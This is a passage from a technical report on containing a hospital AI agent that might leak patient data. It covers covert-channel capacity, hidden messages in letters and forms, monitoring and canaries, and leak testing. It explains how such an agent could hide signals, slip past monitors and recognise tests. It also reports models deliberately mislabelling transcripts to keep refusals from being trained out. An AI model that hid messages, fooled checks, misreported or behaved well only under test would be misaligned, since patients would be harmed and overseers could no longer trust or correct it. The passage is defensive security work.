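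Over an eight-hour day, the hospital's letters would carry about two hidden bits per second, above the acceptable rate of one bit per second. The forms would carry one bit every 48 seconds, well below even the threshold for auditing, yet they could disclose a diagnosis for each of the day's 200 patients. At the acceptable rate, an agent could leak an identity number in half a minute.

The comparison is only about scale. The Orange Book's limits apply to covert channels between programs on one computer, such as signalling by filling up a shared table, not to the wording of a letter. It also accepts slow channels partly because removing them can have serious drawbacks, which is equally true for the hospital.

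A limit on the average rate misses short messages for a mathematical reason as well. Gligor's guide defines capacity as

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t as t → ∞,

where N(t) is the number of different messages the sender could transmit in time t. This is a long-run average. If a channel could carry 30 bits once and then never worked again, its capacity would be zero, although the identity number would be gone. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, accordingly argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge a channel's danger, and propose a "small message criterion" to go with it. The hospital should likewise set limits per patient and per recipient, because a daily total could look small and still include the one fact that matters.

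### Taking choices away from the agent

The hospital can limit capacity by finding and removing the choices the agent doesn't need, without having to detect a message or know the agent's motive. But some of the choices that could carry a message are the reason for using an AI model.

#### The claim form

Fixed fields are the easiest measure to apply. At one bit per word, a 50-word comment box would add 50 bits to the form's other 3. Without the box, staff have to handle any claim that needs an explanation. But fixed fields still let the agent choose between two correct entries, which is the kind of choice that Simmons's inspector could not object to.

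The software that already fills most fields from coded entries can remove that by making these choices too. The agent can't hide messages in a field it neither fills nor influences. However, someone has to write the billing rules and update them when an insurer changes its requirements, and the software will repeat any mistake in the coded entries that an attentive agent might have caught.

Removing some of the form's free choices reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. If software settles two of the three choices, the number of acceptable versions falls from eight to two, but the capacity falls only from 3 bits per form to 1. The agent can still send 200 bits a day, enough to reveal one yes-or-no diagnosis per patient. To protect a one-bit secret, the hospital needs to remove the last choice too.

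If staff can list the equivalent versions of an output, software can replace the agent's choice with a standard one. For example, it can sort treatments by date and always use the same spelling of a drug's name. This does almost no harm when the versions really are equivalent, but it can destroy information when they aren't, such as when a doctor has listed the most urgent problem first.

#### Timing

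Software can also hold the day's claims until evening and submit them in order of case number. This removes the 1,245 bits that an agent could send by choosing the order. It also hides whether a particular form was finished early or late, but not whether a claim is missing. The delay of a few hours hardly matters for claims but may matter for urgent referrals, so staff would need a separate route for those.

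Older computer systems faced similar trade-offs. Gligor describes a channel that used the numbers a system assigned to new programs and could carry between 10 and 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduced this to almost nothing with very little effect on performance. On another system, making the clock less precise slowed work by 5% or 6%. But giving each program its own share of memory, to stop programs from signalling through shared memory, could leave much of the memory idle. The hospital should likewise expect to be able to close some of its channels with little effect on performance, but to lose considerable speed or computing capacity by closing others.

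#### Standard wording in the letter

The letter can hold about 100 times as much hidden data as the form, so restricting it would reduce the possible leak the most. If software assembled the letter from ten standard sentences and the agent only picked one of four versions of each, the agent could hide 20 bits instead of 300. The letters would be stiff, and they would serve unusual patients badly unless the referring doctor added a paragraph. Twenty bits would still be enough to disclose several diagnoses, but not a full identity number.

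In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) offer some evidence that tighter formats leak less. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader, usually the same model, then tried to pick which of two stories went with the word. For five of the seven models, the reader was right in 64% to 79% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, although the word itself never appeared in a story. For example, a model keeping the word "violin" secret described an old stringed instrument.

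Format made a large difference. With short jokes, accuracy stayed between 46% and 55%, partly because models told the same stock joke whatever the word was. Five-paragraph essays averaged about 380 words, not much longer than a referral letter, and their rigid structure kept accuracy near chance for four of the five models tested. For the fifth, accuracy was 71%, apparently because its choice of topic leaked information. A referral letter's topic is fixed in advance, which should help, but these models were not trying to leak, and a hostile agent would make better use of whatever choices a format leaves open.

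Instructions worked less well than a tighter format. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid anything associated with the word, most avoided it so thoroughly that the reader chose the wrong story more often than chance. A reader who knows this can reverse the guess and be right more often than chance.

#### Rewriting by an independent system

A hospital that wants natural prose can have a separate system rewrite the letter before it goes out. American postal censors did this by hand in the Second World War. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording carried a hidden message.

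In *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, paraphrase the text raised the share of wrong bits from 12.8% to 48.7%. Pure guessing would get 50% wrong. If each bit has an independent probability p of arriving wrong, it can carry at most

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.487, this is about 0.0005 bits. The hospital's assumed 60,000 bits a day would therefore fall to about 29, enough for roughly one identity number a day across all the letters. The true figure could be lower, since 48.7% may not differ meaningfully from 50%.

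It could also be much higher, because the agent in that study was not trying to make its message survive a rewrite. The second system has to preserve the medical facts, so a hostile agent could hide a message in its choice of which facts to include. If five facts about a patient were optional, that choice could carry 5 bits, however thoroughly the second system changed the wording. The referring doctor can remove these choices by selecting the facts herself, but each letter would then take more time.

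The rewriter should be a different model, preferably from another developer, because a second copy of the agent may recognise the hidden message and preserve it. It should see only the draft, so that it has nothing else to leak. The hospital must pay for a second model run on every case and accept a new risk of medical error. A paraphrase that turns "no known allergy to penicillin" into "known allergy to penicillin" could change a patient's treatment, and the opposite mistake could kill someone, so the doctor should approve the rewritten letter rather than the draft.

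#### Volume limits

Limits on the length and number of outputs are easy to enforce. The outbox already accepts only one form and one letter per case, and it can also reject any letter over 300 words. If it accepted a second form, the agent could leak another 3 bits by submitting a form with a small mistake and then a corrected one.

However, volume limits reduce hidden capacity only in proportion to the output they cut. A letter half as long can still hide 150 bits, far more than it takes to encode a diagnosis. Tight limits also do the most harm in complicated cases, where the specialist most needs a full account.

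| Measure | Hidden bits left, under the assumptions above | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No comment box on the form | 3 per form | Staff explain unusual claims |
| Software settles two of the form's three choices | 1 per form | Staff maintain billing rules |
| Software settles all three | None in the form's content | The agent cannot correct bad codes |
| Letters of at most 150 words | 150 per letter | Complicated cases do not fit |
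| Ten standard sentences, four versions of each | 20 per letter | Stiff letters that suit unusual cases badly |
| Independent rewriting, with five optional facts | About 5 per letter | A second model and a risk of changed meaning |

### Matching what the agent reads to who receives its work

None of these measures reliably limits the hidden information in a useful letter to less than one bit. To protect a one-bit secret, the hospital has to limit what the writer reads instead, which also prevents unintended leaks like those Holtzman and West found.

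This gives the hospital a reason to use separate copies of the agent for the form and the letter, despite the extra cost. If one copy does both jobs, it has read the patient's medicines and selected history by the time it fills in the form, and it can use the form's 3 bits to pass some of that to the insurer. A copy that works only from the fields the insurer may see can still hide 3 bits in the form, but it has no forbidden facts about the patient to send. A copy that reads only what the surgeon may read can hide 300 bits in the letter without revealing anything new to the surgeon. The clinic would still have to limit who opens the letter, because its clerks may not be entitled to read everything the surgeon can.

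## Monitoring for misuse

Even when the hospital limits what the agent reads and fixes where its documents go, the agent can still leak a few facts to the wrong reader in a useful letter. Monitoring may reveal such a leak or the failure of another defence, although it does not prevent the leak. The hospital can monitor what the agent reads, what it sends, and whether patients' data turns up elsewhere.

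| Where the hospital looks | What a careless leaker leaves | What a careful leaker still leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads | Requests for records outside its cases | A log entry for the record it leaked from |
| Sends | Copied passages, a second patient's details | The exact text of every form and letter |
| Elsewhere | Many patients' data on sale or on a public page | Perhaps nothing, if the receiver keeps quiet |

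The traces in the last column are more useful for investigating a leak than for detecting one. If a politician's diagnosis reaches a newspaper, the log shows which copies of the agent opened the politician's record, and the stored letters show what those copies wrote. *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a booklet from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a scheme that lasted three years because a hospital did not monitor access. But the hospital's audit log later supported guilty pleas.

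### Checking what the agent sends

Data loss prevention software inspects data leaving an organisation and blocks or reports anything that looks sensitive. The simplest method, pattern matching, searches for text with a known form, such as nine digits near the words "social security number". Fingerprinting splits each document the organisation wants to protect into short overlapping passages and stores a number computed from the exact characters of each passage. If an outgoing message produces the same numbers, it contains a copied passage. Classifiers trained on examples of sensitive and harmless text estimate which kind a new message resembles.

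Commercial products often combine several methods. According to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), they require either expensive equipment on site or a connection to the cloud, where another company inspects the documents. The cloud version would create another way for data to leave the hospital.

The hospital also can't use these products in the usual way, because all of the agent's letters are about somebody's health and a classifier that recognises medical text would flag all 200 every day. The hospital needs rules about what a particular document should not contain, such as an insurance number in a letter or a sentence from psychiatric notes that the doctor did not select. Even a crude check for those notes is worth running, because the agent has never seen them if the limits on reading work, so a match would mean that the broker had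 failed.

Content matching fails when the same information takes another form, because patterns match the usual format of data such as identity numbers, and fingerprints match exact wording rather than meaning. Even ordinary handling can break a match. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) found that data loss prevention tools missed sensitive numbers in scanned documents because converting the scans to text had garbled the words the tools searched for or moved them away from the number.

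Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that rewording easily defeats fixed rules, while classifiers that look at meaning raise more false alarms. Detection is harder still when an agent summarises records, because it rewords nearly everything it reads, so a legitimate letter and one that leaks data may both contain no copied passages. A good classifier could still recognise a reworded diagnosis, but not a signal that only the receiver can read. No test of the text can detect a perfectly hidden message.

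### Comparing the agent with normal behaviour

Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour without considering what messages mean. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues describe software that builds a baseline of users' normal behaviour and flags large deviations. They suggest it for catching someone who impersonates another user, since a stranger tends to behave differently from the account's owner. It is probably less suited to catching a leaking agent, which uses its own account and mostly does its normal work.

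Baselines for hospital staff depend on how people work. Yeng and colleagues simulated a year of hospital logs for 53 employees in 12 roles and 19 departments, modelling their shifts and the usual path of inpatients, outpatients and emergency cases. In such a log, a dental nurse who opens cancer records at night stands out. But the agent has no shift or department, it handles patients from every part of the hospital, and many copies of it may work at once.

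Suppose the database logs every item the agent opens, such as a test result or prescription, and a case involves 100 items. The agent generates 20,000 log entries a day, or one every 1.4 seconds over eight hours. A clerk who did ten cases a day in the same way would generate 1,000. Judged by the clerk's baseline, the agent would appear to be stealing data every day. If the hospital sets the alarm at 25,000 entries to allow for busy days, and the broker fails, the agent could open the equivalent of 50 extra patients' records without setting it off.

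A baseline for each case works much better than one for the daily total. The agent's work is more regular than a clerk's, so a case with 130 entries would stand out even on a day with a normal total.

If software learns a baseline from the agent's past behaviour, and the agent has leaked data since its first day, the baseline will include leaking. Comparing copies of the agent with one another does not solve this, because they may all behave the same way. The hospital should therefore derive the baseline from the task. It has already listed the fields that the form and the letter need, so any read outside that list is abnormal from the first day.

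Letters are harder to check because no list specifies their wording. The hospital could have a different model write letters from the same records and look for consistent differences, which requires a second model run. It would also have to repeat the comparison whenever it replaced the agent's model. A new model may write differently for harmless reasons, and staff could easily mistake its usual style for misuse, or overlook misuse because they assume it is just the model's style.

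### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 2 of the day's 20,000 reads are malicious, meaning that the agent opens an item in order to leak it. A detector flags 95% of malicious reads and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alerts
- 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false alerts

Only 1.9 of the roughly 202 alerts a day are real, or 0.9%. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 34 hours of staff time a day. Staff who find more than 100 false alarms for every real one are also likely to start closing alerts without looking properly.

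In general, if b is the share of reads that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Because the base rate b is only 0.0001 here, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate f. Perfect detection would raise the number of true alerts only from 1.9 to 2, and more than 99% of alerts would still be false. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

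*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces this argument to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson. Erbacher writes that the data-mining detectors of that period proved unworkable because their false-alarm rates were too high, and that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low the rate has to be.

The hospital can change the result by judging whole cases instead of single reads, or by using a narrower rule. In the middle row below, we assume that the two malicious reads fall in different cases and that the detector judges a case as accurately as it judged a read. In the last row, the rule flags only reads outside the assigned patient's record or the task's list of fields. We assume, for illustration, that this rule catches half the malicious reads and wrongly flags one harmless read in 100,000, perhaps because of a booking error.

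| Rule | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Staff time a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad, applied to each read | 1.9 | 200 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| Broad, applied to each case | 1.9 | 2.0 | 49% | 39 minutes |
| Narrow, applied to each read | 1.0 | 0.2 | 83% | 12 minutes |

Staff can investigate every alert from the narrow rule, so it would probably catch more misuse in practice, even though it misses ten times as many malicious reads as the broad rule. The hospital could use the narrow rule for immediate alerts and keep the broad rule's results for later investigations.

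These calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, which is reasonable for careless behaviour but not for an agent that plans around the rule. The hospital can measure false alarms during ordinary work, but not how well the rule detects an adversary the hospital has never caught. If the agent leaks data only from fields it needed for its task, the narrow rule's detection rate is zero. If each malicious read had an independent 50% chance of triggering an alert, ten reads would almost certainly trigger at least one, but a method that escapes the rule once will probably escape it every time.

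### Canary records

A canary record is a fake record that the hospital plants so that its use or appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. An article from Symantec (2003) compares it to the invented towns that mapmakers add to catch people who copy their maps. The article also proposes a fake patient called "John F. Kennedy". An employee who opens that record is probably snooping, since no such patient exists. The hospital can infer this without a list of who may see which patient, and false alarms should be rare.

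A fake record might tempt a curious clerk, but the hospital's agent never browses the database. The broker opens only the records for the agent's cases, so a fake record elsewhere would stay untouched unless the broker failed or someone stole a more powerful login. It is still worth planting one to help detect either event.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) shows how much the position of a canary matters. In an exploratory test, a small AI model tried to export protected records from a mock database. It ignored every decoy, used a real key that the system had left exposed, and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model under three conditions.

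| Exposed key | Sessions with records exported | Sessions in which the system identified the agent and cut off its access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Replaced with a canary | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key provided all the prevention, and the canary key added detection. In a later trial, an agent that had a legitimate task and already held the correct key used the canary key anyway and lost its access. Using a canary key is therefore weaker evidence of bad intent in an AI agent than in a person. The experiments used one target and two small models, so they provide little evidence of how a leading model would behave.

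#### A fake case in the queue

The hospital could test its own agent with a canary, a fake patient added to the day's cases. The policy enforcer would have to hold back the claim, because sending it would bill an insurer for treatment that never happened, and it would also hold back the letter. Staff could then check the letter against the record they had written themselves, and watch the fake patient's phone number and email address for contact. Any contact would suggest that data had leaked by a route the hospital had overlooked. Because the letter would never reach the clinic, the test could not catch a clerk there who was waiting for a hidden message. Testing that route would require the clinic's management to cooperate.

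Fake cases reveal frequent leaks much sooner than rare ones. Suppose the hospital adds two fake cases a day and can recognise any leak from them. An agent that leaks from every case would be caught on the first day. One that leaks from a random 1% of cases would leak from a fake case about once in 50 working days, while also leaking data about 100 real patients. An agent that leaks only one particular politician's data might never leak from a fake case.

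### Canaries hidden in documents

In March 2026, Raz and colleagues published a method for catching leaks that uses steganography to hide an identifier in a document's text. One version marks real documents with changes that readers can't see, such as swapping letters for identical-looking ones from another alphabet. The other uses GPT-2 to write a fake document whose word choices encode the identifier, then adds invisible marks. When someone submits either kind of document to an AI service, a filter looks for the identifier before the model processes the text.

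The researchers tested 100 files of each kind. The table shows how often the filter recovered the identifier.

| What happened to the text first | Marked real document | Fake document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary copying and pasting | 100% | 99% |
| Standard clean-up by software | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden marks | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by an AI model | 0% | 0% |

Adding more marks did not always make a document safer. When the researchers added one more kind of invisible mark to the fake documents, the recovery rate after deliberate removal fell from 97% to zero, because removing the marks also damaged text that the decoder needed.

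The method avoids false alarms almost completely. The identifier is a 128-bit code computed with a secret key. Even with 10 million valid codes on file, a random code has about a 3 in 10³² chance of matching one. In tests, 800 checks of unmarked text produced no false matches.

They also tested the filter against ransomware that used an AI model to pick out valuable files from a folder of 288, two of which were canaries. They ran the attack once with each kind of canary, and each time the filter stopped it at the first request that contained a canary, before the ransomware had encrypted anything.

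This would help the hospital if someone copied whole files into an outside AI service that ran the filter, but not if the thief ran a model privately. It also does little about the referral letter. The enforcer could search each letter for identifiers, but the agent writes new prose from what it reads, which is close to the paraphrasing that destroyed every mark.

A canary can also go into the text that the model reads at each step. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) places fake credentials there and keeps the real ones in the software that runs the tools. The model never needs a credential, so any credential in its answer is a clear warning. The defence also monitors the model's internal activity before it produces any output. However, it does not cover credentials that leave inside a structured tool call, and the hospital's agent hands over all its work through tools.

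### When the agent can recognise the fake

Bowen and colleagues define a perfect decoy by a simple experiment. An adversary sees one real document and one decoy, and has to pick the real one. The decoy is perfect if

Pr[the adversary picks correctly] = 1/2,

which is the same as guessing. They also want the legitimate user to pick correctly every time, so that decoys do not disrupt ordinary work. Both conditions can hold when the thief and the user are different people. If the hospital's agent is both, the same probability would have to be 1/2 and 1.

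The hospital can avoid the contradiction by having the enforcer software, rather than the agent, keep track of which cases are fake. The agent can then process every case the same way, while the enforcer stops the forms and letters for fake cases from going out. The billing office and whoever compiles the hospital's statistics would also need the list of fake cases.

Decoys have to look real, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that fooling an insider who knows about the decoys is an open problem. In their test, they lured 20 outsiders to computers seeded with decoys, and five set off an alarm. Some of the other 15 may have been just curious. They did not test insiders using their own logins.

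Two studies suggest that a capable model may often spot synthetic records. *Almost Clinical* (Sharoff, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written mental health records were coherent and used the right terms, but lacked clinical detail and contained errors about medicines and diagnostic procedures. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) tested whether two models could tell if samples of 20 rows came from real or synthetic census data. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time in most test conditions, though each condition had only 8 to 12 trials. A small Llama model could not tell them apart. It called nearly every sample real in one census dataset and every sample synthetic in the other. Results from census data may not carry over to medical records, but current models are also stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

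Clues about what to look for can make an agent much better at identifying decoy computer systems. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one agent correctly identified them in 97% of cases with clues and 19% without.

Limiting what the agent can read may make fake records harder for it to spot. *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (Lin, 2025) found that AI models could generate realistic health records with a few fields, but failed to keep the relationships between fields realistic as the number of fields grew. An agent that sees one patient at a time, without a name and with only the fields its task needs, has less to compare. The hospital could also change the identifying details in a real record. The result would look more convincing, but it would reuse a patient's data for a purpose the patient may not expect.

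If the agent recognises the fake cases, it can handle them properly and leak only from real ones. So months without a canary alarm are only weak evidence that the agent isn't leaking, although an alarm is strong evidence that something is wrong.

Some marks work without fooling the agent. The enforcer can add a different reference number to each recipient's copy of a letter after the agent has written it. If a photograph of the letter later appears online, the number shows whose copy it was. The number does not help if someone reveals the diagnosis without sharing the letter.

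### AI systems as reviewers

A second AI model could compare every letter with the patient's record and the doctor's selection, and flag facts that the specialist does not need. Unlike pattern matching, it can recognise a fact that has been reworded. It can also read all 60,000 words a day, which would tire a human reviewer. If it wrongly flagged 5% of honest letters, doctors would have to check about ten extra letters a day, which is manageable.

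The reviewer must also read sensitive data, so it could leak that data too. The hospital should give it no tools and accept only fixed answers from it, such as "pass", "flag" or "cannot decide".

An AI reviewer may also give a false answer on purpose. In summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which an AI agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The models only had to label whether the agent had followed its instructions, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said that developers would penalise the opposite label, the rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so the stated use of the label caused much of the difference.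 Some models acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning and then labelled it as compliance.

These figures do not estimate how often a reviewer would hide a data leak, because the researchers picked the transcripts by hand, on subjects that Claude models tend to care about, and none concerned leaked records. The lower rates they found for other developers' models do not show that those models are more honest in general. A stricter definition of compliance and an option to decline each greatly reduced the mislabelling, but neither eliminated it.

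The finding matters most for leaks that a model might consider justified. If the agent writes a letter telling an insurer about a fraudulent bill, a reviewer with similar values may approve it. A reviewer from another developer is less likely to share the agent's aims, though it could still agree about the fraud. The hospital should also ask the reviewer a narrow factual question, such as whether the letter mentions any condition outside the doctor's selection, without saying what will happen to the agent if the answer is yes.

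Staff should then reread a random sample of the letters that the reviewer passed, chosen by software that neither model can influence. If they read ten of the day's 200 letters, and the reviewer passes one bad letter a day, the sample will include a bad letter about once every 20 working days.

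## Testing the containment and responding to a leak

A hospital can monitor its agent for months without learning whether its defences work, because an agent that never tries to leak data never tests them. The hospital therefore has to attack the defences itself, most reliably with tests that don't involve the agent. It has to do this before the agent handles its first case and again after every change to the system.

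### Testing every exit with a plain program

An exit test replaces the agent with a short program that tries to send data out. The program runs in the agent's sandbox with the agent's tools and credentials, so it faces the same policy enforcer. The test could work like this:

1. Staff create a fake patient and a list of random strings, one for each attempt.
2. They set up receivers outside the hospital, such as a web server, a mailbox, and their own account on any outside site that the agent can reach.
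3. They send a string to each receiver from an unrestricted computer, to confirm that the receiver would record an arrival.
4. The program tries every exit from inside the sandbox, each time with the fake record and a new string.
5. Staff search the receivers, the logs and the shared folders. If a string turns up where it should not, it identifies the exit that let it through.

The program should also attempt reads and changes that the agent has no right to make.

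| What the program tries | What success would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Open a page on the staff's web server | A gap in the network isolation |
| Look up an internet address that contains the string | A gap that remains even when web pages are blocked |
| Upload a file to an allowed site under another account | A proxy that checks the site but not the account |
| Submit a second letter for the same case | An outbox that stays open |
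| Crash while holding the fake record | Error reports that carry patient data |
| Leave a file for the next case to find | Incomplete deletion between patients |
| Request another patient's record, or use an expired credential | A broker that allows forbidden reads |
| Edit a log entry | A way for the agent to hide its tracks |

Staff should then switch off the proxy and run the program again. Some security software lets traffic through when it fails.

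An enforcer with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same request, so a test rarely needs repeating. If a model makes the decision, one refusal is much weaker evidence, because the model may allow the same request next time.

A plain program tries only the exits that staff have thought of. To find others, the hospital can hire security testers, or ask a capable AI model to break out of a copy of the system that holds only fake records. Any exit the model finds is real, whatever the model's motives, but a failure to find one is weaker evidence because the model may not have tried very hard, especially if it is the same model that runs the agent.

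### Changing a secret that should not matter

Exit tests can't find a message hidden in a document that the enforcer is right to send. To look for one, the hospital can process the same case twice, changing one fact that should not affect the result. For example, a fake patient with a knee injury could have a psychiatrist visit on record in only one version. The knee claim should be the same in both, so comparing them is a practical check of noninterference. The comparison should cover everything the insurer can observe, including when the claim arrives and whether it arrives at all.

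The best first check is to compare what the model reads in the two versions. If the broker withholds the psychiatrist's notes, the model's context should be the same in both, character for character. If the contexts match, even a hostile model cannot signal the difference unless the fact reaches it some other way, such as through a slower database response. One comparison is enough for that pair of records.

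Staff need to compare outputs from different versions of the record when the model has to read something that one of its recipients may not see, as when a single copy writes both the form and the letter. They check whether the outputs reveal which version the model read. This takes many runs, because a model's output is partly random and two letters would differ even if the secret had no effect.

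#### Measuring the leak

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, describe how to measure a leak without knowing how a system works inside. The tester runs the system on chosen secrets and tries to guess each secret from the output. The lowest error rate that any guesser could achieve is the Bayes risk. If secret s has probability π(s) and leads to output o with probability P(o|s), the Bayes risk is

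R* = 1 − Σₒ maxₛ P(o|s) π(s).

Min-entropy leakage compares the best guess made with the output to the best guess made without it:

log₂ [(1 − R*) / maxₛ π(s)].

Mutual information measures how much the output reduces uncertainty about the secret on average:

I(S; O) = Σ p(s, o) × log₂ [p(s, o) / (p(s) p(o))],

where the sum covers every pair of secret and output. As Cherubin and colleagues explain, mutual information corresponds to an attacker with unlimited guesses, and min-entropy leakage to one who gets a single guess.

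Suppose two billing codes, A and B, are both correct for the knee injury. A test uses two versions of the record equally often, one showing that the patient has seen a psychiatrist and one not. The agent picks A in 60% of runs with the first version and 40% with the second. An insurance clerk who uses the code to guess whether the patient has seen a psychiatrist will be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits, but the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. A supplier that reports a leak of "0.03 bits" should therefore state which measure it used.

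Min-entropy leakage can also miss a leak. If 1% of patients have a disease and a certain phrase in the letter raises the probability to 9%, the best single guess is still that the patient is healthy. The measured leakage is therefore zero, even though the reader has learned that the disease is nine times as likely. Testers can avoid this by giving the fake patient the disease in half the runs.

#### How many runs a small leak needs

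Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real leak. If the code lets the clerk guess correctly with probability 0.5 + δ, the test needs about 1/δ² runs of each version.

| Clerk guesses correctly | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Runs of each version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.26 bits | About 95 |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 0.14 bits | About 390 |
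| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 0.03 bits | About 9,800 |

The last row requires 19,600 runs in total, as many cases as the agent handles in 98 working days. The hospital can run test copies side by side, so cost is a bigger obstacle than time. It would also have to repeat the test for each fact it wanted to protect. With 20 such tests, it should expect one false alarm even if nothing leaks.

These figures assume that the tester knows to look at the billing code. In a letter, the signal could be anywhere, and the agent will probably never write the same 300 words twice. Counting how often each letter appears with each version of the record is therefore misleading. Each letter in the sample appears with only one version, so the count suggests that every letter reveals the secret perfectly, but it doesn't help the tester guess the secret from a new letter.

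Cherubin and colleagues instead use machine learning. One of their methods guesses the secret behind a new output from the most similar output seen before. In one simulation with 10,000 possible outputs, this method needed 333 examples, while counting needed 35,016. The method has this advantage only if similar outputs tend to come from the same secret. In a system the researchers built to break that pattern, it needed 29,863 examples and counting needed 22,908. A hostile agent could also break the pattern by hiding its signal in a greeting and keeping the rest of the letter the same. The researchers recommend running several methods and using whichever settles on an answer fastest.

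No method can guarantee an accurate estimate from a limited number of runs, as Cherubin and colleagues point out. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) reaches a similar result for another measure, maximal leakage, mainly because even a very rare secret can abruptly change the measure's value. No practical number of runs would reveal a well-hidden signal encrypted with a key that the agent and the clerk share. A clear difference between the two versions is strong evidence of a leak, but a low estimate doesn't rule one out, because it shows only that the hospital's best guesser failed.

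### What a clean test proves

Another way to test the agent is to give it chances to leak and count how often it does. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When there are no leaks, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible leak rate | In the hospital |
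| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | Two cases a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One case every five working days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Five cases a year |

If the agent leaks once in 300 trials, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or three cases a day.

The confidence level also depends on how many attempts the hospital needs to get a clean result. An agent that leaks in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials by luck. If staff reword its instructions after each failure, without making any real difference, and then repeat the test, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Staff should therefore decide in advance how many trials to run, and report the failures along with the pass.

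The trials must also resemble the cases that matter. Testers who run the agent three hundred times on one fake patient with a sprained wrist will learn almost nothing about what it would do with a politician's record or evidence of fraud.

#### An agent that recognises the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave well only for as long as the test lasts, as Claude Opus 4's results in Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggest. Suppose an agent recognises a share r of the trials, never leaks in those, and otherwise leaks at its usual rate p. Its leak rate in the test is then p(1 − r), so 300 clean trials show only that

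p ≤ 0.01 / (1 − r).

If the agent recognises 90% of the trials, its rate in real work could be as high as 10%, or 20 cases a day. If it recognises them all, the test puts no upper limit on that rate. The hospital doesn't know what share of the trials the agent recognises, and a capable agent may not reveal it.

Paired runs have the same weakness when they compare outputs, because an agent that suspects a test can leave out the signal. The hospital could make the test harder to recognise by using real cases. Software would occasionally copy a case, change one fact in the copy, run the agent on both, and send out only the documents from the original. The changed fact might still look odd beside the rest of the record, and the test would reuse real patients' data.

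Exit tests avoid the problem because the plain program always tries to send the data, and the enforcer applies the same rules whether or not anyone is testing it. The result holds for real work as long as the software and its settings are the same. Staff should run the program on the live system with a fake patient, because the settings of a separate test system can drift from those in daily use.

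### When the hospital finds a leak

Suppose that a reviewer discovers, 40 working days after the hospital introduced a new model, that one claim form used its billing code to signal a psychiatric visit to an insurance clerk. The hospital should respond in this order:

1. **Revoke the credentials.** The broker cancels every open credential and stops issuing new ones, and the enforcer holds all outgoing documents. This works even if a copy of the agent keeps running, and it does not need the agent's cooperation.
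2. **Stop every copy of the model that has similar access.** This includes any other agent built on the same model, such as one that schedules appointments. Staff should pause the copies rather than delete them, since their contexts are evidence.
3. **Preserve the logs that the agent could not alter.** These are the database's record of reads and the enforcer's record of what went where. The broker normally destroys each case's files, so staff must switch that off at once. They should also save the exact model version and standing instructions, and ask any outside host to keep its records.
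4. **Size the possible loss by what the agent read.** The hospital has seen one diagnosis leave, but an agent that hid one signal may have hidden others.

The new model has handled 8,000 cases in its 40 days. If no patient came up twice and the hospital's claims go to 20 insurers in equal numbers, the possible loss looks like this:

| Basis for the estimate | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| What the hospital saw leave | 1 |
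| Every case that went to the same insurer | 400 |
| Every record the model read | 8,000 |

The hospital should start from 8,000 and reduce the figure to 400 only if it can show that the clerk was the only unauthorised receiver, that each claim went to the right insurer, and that no copy carried data from one case to another. Exit tests help with the last two, but nothing in the logs would rule out a second receiver. The hospital should not treat the agent's own account as evidence or use another copy of the same model to analyse the logs.

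Stopping the agent is expensive. If a clerk can do ten cases a day, the hospital needs 20 clerks to replace the agent. The hospital should arrange this cover before it deploys the agent, because otherwise it will be tempted to leave the other copies running while it investigates.

#### Why one bad copy casts doubt on all

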